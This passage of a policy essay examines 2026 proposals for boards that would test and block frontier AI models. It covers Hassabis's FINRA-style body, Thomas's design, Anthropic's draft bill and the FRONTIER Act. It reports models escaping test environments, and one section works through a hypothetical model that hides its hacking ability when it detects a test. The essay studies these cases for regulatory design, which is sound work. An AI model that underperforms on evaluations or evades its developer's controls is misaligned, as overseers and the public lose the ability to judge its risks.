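Central banks have another defence in the financial markets. When Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, proposed an independent Bank of England in 1988, he admitted that any later government could repeal the law, but he expected markets to deter it because the announcement alone would damage confidence. Announcing the end of a board on pathogens would not cause a market panic, so the law has to provide the deterrent, for example by requiring two votes a year apart with an auditor's report between them. During that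 year the board should keep its full powers and be able to impose conditions that last beyond its closure, because owners who expect it to disappear will already be planning for what they can do afterwards.

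## Boards proposed for the most capable AI systems

Plans for a board to vet AI models gained support quickly in the summer of 2026, after the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models within days of their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got round a safeguard in one of them, Fable 5. TechCentral reports that, according to Anthropic, they only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It found weaknesses and in one case wrote a program to exploit them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then put Fable 5 and the other model, Mythos 5, under export controls, using rules written for physical goods.

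Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it still had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. Customers got them back after two weeks, according to TechCentral, or nearly three, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the demands excessive, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, and Anthropic complained that its negotiations had followed no rules, protocol or playbook.

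In the earlier laboratory example, the threat of closure works because the developer knows which precautions will keep the laboratory open. After June, AI companies had every reason to believe the government's threat but could not tell what would prevent the next order. This uncertainty gave them a reason to want a regulator, though not necessarily a strict one.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most capable models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers. AI companies would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Most of its board members would be independent technical experts, and the rest would come from industry, government and the open-source community, which publishes AI models for anyone to use and alter.

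The remit covers AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as deception and other dangers from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. At first, companies could choose to submit a model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and open models, but not systems from start-ups or universities.

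The body would therefore start as an adviser and gain a veto later. It matters who decides when the tests are reliable enough, because a company that expects to fail them has a reason to keep finding fault with them. The time limit could also cause problems, as deadlines seem to have done at the Food and Drug Administration, even though its reviewers have far longer than a month.

Hassabis thinks companies will volunteer because being tested shows that a laboratory matters, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". A company may submit a model for the prestige, but it is less likely to hold back a model that fails for the same reason when a rival is about to release its own. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former head of the US communications regulator, points out that bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because those who ignored their standards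 faced a real penalty.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wants the body to be able to slow the whole industry if needed. A company that slows down alone loses customers, so every company might prefer a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. An order binding all the body's members would solve this problem among them, but Hassabis has not explained how a US body would compel Chinese developers to take part.

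A slowdown is a much bigger decision than refusing one model, and under Tucker's conditions it is too big for an insulated agency. The remit could let the board decide on single models but require a vote in Congress for anything that stops the whole industry.

The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the proposal, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it a good starting point. After June, they were comparing the proposed body with unpredictable orders from Washington rather than with no regulation, so their approval doesn't show that the body would be weak.

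### The Treasury's plan and a more detailed version

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar one. Under that plan, the regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The plan was meant to satisfy both the AI companies and Wall Street firms that feared cyberattacks, and it would give both groups a larger part in setting standards. The funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were still unclear.

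*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, fills in most of these gaps. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, had suggested an AI version of FINRA in April, before the companies took up the idea.

- **Members.** Every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market are that large. The government supervisor would set the threshold, because established companies could move it to suit themselves.
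- **Board.** Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Terms would be staggered and longer than four years, and only the board could remove its members.
- **Powers.** Staff would audit developers from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company that built it.
- **Appeals.** A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle. It could then seek a formal ruling and appeal to the board, the supervisor and finally a federal court.
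- **Money.** Companies that rent out computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate.

The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that already tests models. It would approve every rule and the budget. If the board failed to write a rule the supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could write it.

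Thomas's rule on internal use fills a gap that a pre-release test would leave. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, refers to recent incidents in which models used only inside a company escaped from their test environments. A board that examined models only after a company applied to release them would not have examined these in time.

The levy is meant partly to pay for staff. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress normally lets civil servants earn, and 200 would cost $200 million. He admits that lawmakers could give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom, but argues that in practice they have given them only to supervised private bodies, which they have set up for stockbroking, electricity grids and horse racing.

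Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the numbers that make the models work, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Thomas would let an American company deploy an open model only if the model is on a government register and the company attests that it has not weakened the safeguards. He accepts that this would not stop a determined individual, but he thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

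### Agencies, auditors and judges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a public agency instead of a private body. In a June essay, he argued for one like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. If the agency certified models the way the FAA certifies aircraft, no model could go on the market until the agency approved it.

The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn is weaker. CNA, citing Politico, reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, which would stay available until the judge agreed.

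The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The casualty threshold is low for a law on catastrophes, but it would be hard to show that a risk is imminent. A model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people would cause 1,000 expected deaths, yet its developer could plausibly argue that no disaster was imminent.

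The draft would also bar any other part of the government from suspending a model, which would prevent a repeat of the June suspension. Anthropic would obviously benefit from that clause, but so would other developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July.

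The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on inspection and disclosure. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to publish descriptions of their models, keep a plan for managing risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The largest developers would have the most duties.

California's Senate Bill 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have used its certificate as a defence. Companies could still have sold models without a certificate, so the scheme would have influenced only those that worried about lawsuits. If several organisations offered certificates, developers could also have chosen the most lenient one. The bill did not pass the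 state senate that year.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send the European Commission a formal alert. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and require the company to restrict or recall it, or it may take no action.

A board would have the most direct control if governments put all advanced AI development into one project. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium with such a monopoly in 2023. A board with binding powers over the project could stop work by instructing its staff, and no rival could take its customers. But the board could not check the project's claims against another developer's results, and anyone who captured the board would control the only advanced AI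 in the world.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed a framework for more public control of AI companies, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a new federal authority, funded by charter fees, would license smaller companies. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. Each company's board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

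Jayapal's plan would let the public raise concerns that a technical board would probably leave out, such as jobs. But having Congress vote on each large company's charter would bring back much of the political pressure that insulation is supposed to remove. A company could lobby for its charter, and a majority could refuse one because it disliked the owner's politics. The plan partly avoids this by leaving tests of individual systems to the government's technical staff.

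### Which bodies could stop a release

By the test used for other boards, a body decides only if its finding takes legal effect without anyone else adopting it.

| Design | Who examines the model | Main power | Does that body decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, first stage | Its own experts | To test models that companies volunteer | No, it advises |
| Hassabis's body, second stage | Its own experts | To keep a failing model out of the US market | Yes |
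| Treasury-backed plan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thomas's design | Its own staff | To require tests before use and penalise violations | Yes, subject to a supervisor and the courts |
| Amodei's agency | A federal agency | To block a model | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | To report an imminent risk | No, a judge decides |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | To audit developers | No, they check and report |
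| California's SB 813 | Private certifiers | To give a developer a defence in court | No, they certify |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | To alert the European Commission | No, it advises |
| One international project | The project's board | To order the staff to stop | Yes, if its powers are binding |
| Jayapal's charters | Government testers | To refuse approval of a high-risk system | Yes, but Congress decides on large companies' charters |

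Tucker would justify a board's veto by the government's inability to keep its promises, rather than by the board's expertise. The events of June somewhat weaken that justification for AI. The government stopped two finished models from a major company, at considerable cost, so it was not too timid to act. But it gave way within three weeks, and it has changed its mind about how strictly to treat AI companies. A board might do more to make the government's decisions consistent than to make them tougher.

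### A model that hides what it can do

The difference between a board's veto and a judge's order is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous. In a hypothetical test, a model tries to break into 100 simulated networks and passes if it gets into fewer than ten. A new model gets into four, but when the examiners disguise the same tasks as routine work for a customer, it gets into 30. The model apparently performs worse when it can tell it is being tested.

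Thomas's body could refuse to pass the model, since its rules could require a reliable result as well as a low score. The company would probably argue that the second test was easier for some innocent reason. The model would stay unreleased during the appeal unless the law allowed temporary use with extra safeguards. Frazier wants Congress to decide in advance whether to allow such use. In the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan, the company could release the model on schedule whatever the examiners thought.

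Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would have to decide whether concealment was an imminent risk. They might conclude that the model was evading its developer's controls, or that it had only done badly in a test. If they reported an imminent risk, the Commerce Department would have to agree and then persuade a judge, and customers could keep using the model in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how much the standard of proof matters. Suppose that five of every 100 new models hide a dangerous ability, and that a concealment test flags four of those five but also ten of the other 95.

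| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 |
| Honest models | 10 | 85 |

Only four of the 14 flagged models, about 29 percent, are dangerous. A judge who had to be more than half sure that a model was dangerous before blocking it would let all 14 go ahead. A board that refused every flagged model would stop the four dangerous ones but also delay ten honest ones. Refusing them all does less harm overall if releasing a dangerous model is more than two and a half times as harmful as delaying an honest one (10 ÷ 4). It probably is if the delay lasts a month and the danger is a serious cyberattack, but perhaps not if appeals take two years.

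These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that there is no settled science of testing advanced AI. Models outgrow the tests, evaluators do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate soon goes out of date because developers keep changing the system. Concealment is another difficulty, since one of the 86 models that passed should have failed. A board that suspects concealment should also look at evidence the model cannot easily influence, such as records of how the company trained it.

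### Who pays the examiners and who joins the board

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. It proposes that money from outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing equipment.

This separation is sensible, but Congress can cut a grant, and a few rich donors could shape the standards as much as the companies would. Thomas's levy avoids both dangers by working almost like a tax. But it does not completely separate the examiners from the industry, because some companies that would pay it, including Google, both rent out computing power and develop AI models.

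The same article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members of a board gradually acquire interests that conflict with their role. Thomas relies on independent governors to prevent this. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Its rules bar a public governor from having a material business relationship with a member company, but someone who hopes to work for one later could still qualify.

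Thomas's method of choosing governors could make the drift worse. A new governor would need the support of a majority of the independent governors and a majority of the industry governors, so that both sides respected the choice. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could therefore block any candidate. If three independent governors left and the industry side rejected every replacement, industry would have ten votes to the independents' nine. The law could prevent this by suspending one industry vote for each empty independent seat.

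The board also has to be independent of the government. Thomas accepts that since *Slaughter* the president controls whichever agency supervises the board, so he relies on the board being a nonprofit whose members the president cannot dismiss. But the agency could veto candidates, reject the budget and edit the rules. Thomas would limit the edits to certain subjects, require public reasons and let courts settle disputes. The minimum levy would protect some of the board's funding. These safeguards would make political interference slower and more visible, though a determined president could still keep strict candidates off the board.

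Secrecy gives the government another means of control over the board. A board that tests every leading model will learn which ones can break into a power grid, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect the board to be a prime target for foreign spies. Some governors would therefore need security clearances, which the government can refuse. The board could turn into an arm of the intelligence services if it treated too much as secret, but if it avoided secret work altogether, the United States might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

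Even a fully independent board would not stop the government from using its other powers. Hassabis's plan would leave export controls in place, and after June the R Street Institute, a think tank, called them "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any inconvenient company. Other countries would also have little protection. TechCentral, a South African publication, complains that the plan gives African governments no say over a body that would decide which models reach them.

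### How private regulation of stockbrokers became federal

Frazier doubts that a private AI regulator would stay private for long. In 1934, Congress gave American stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. A later law extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which eventually led to FINRA.

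The exchanges did not always regulate well, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review their rules and punishments, write its own rules and enforce the law directly. The private bodies still did most of the daily work, but the government increasingly decided how they did it. Frazier expects the same in AI, because a body that can keep a company's main product off the market will attract demands for closer supervision, and each added approval or appeal step will slow it down.

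Thomas's design partly addresses this because it would have a strong supervisor from the start, rather than adding one after forty years of disappointing results. But it would also have many of the delays from the start. Its main advantages over an ordinary agency would then be higher pay, steadier funding and governors whom the president cannot dismiss.

Frazier would instead create several small bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would test models and give advice. Federal agencies would either make any decision to block a model themselves or ensure that a prompt public review came first. CAISI would set minimum standards for all the bodies.

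Frazier's plan could miss the model that hides its abilities. Concealment is neither a cyber risk nor a biological one, so each body could reasonably leave it to another. The cyber body would see a score of four and pass the model. CAISI could close the gap by making a concealment test part of the minimum standard, but it would then be doing some of the most important work itself, and the plan would look more like the single regulator Frazier wants to avoid.

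### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, no expert board in the United States had the power to stop the release of an AI model, and nobody had turned the Treasury's plan into an agency. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or in early 2027. No established news outlet had reported a launch by early December.

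*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives further details of that report. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies' body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself.

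They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the body will set standards that keep competitors out. Without a public supervisor, the body could not force anyone to obey, so it would avoid most of the constitutional problems raised by private power. But it would also lack the exemption from competition law that Thomas thinks such cooperation needs, so its members could be taken to court for agreeing to slow down together.

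The government's own policy was voluntary. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. On 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

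The companies will therefore choose their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment there, and the committees will belong to the companies they check. The accord may still be useful, because if the auditors publish their findings, a later regulator will at least know which controls the companies have and which have failed.

On 4 October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its subjects include standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. At its first meeting the group set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's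 *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, and a council of presidential science advisers will study the risks.

In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton says the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". He is considering making companies report incidents, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. But his task force is set up as an advisory body, and its members work for the president. It could still matter if it recommends a regulator. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, which could give the three companies' plan official backing.

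Other governments have mostly asked for promises too. In November, Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear who would enforce the commitments.

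A binding board in the United States would need a law, and Congress had not passed one. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and would require audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

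Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory rules on the most advanced models, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill creating a board, an override would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
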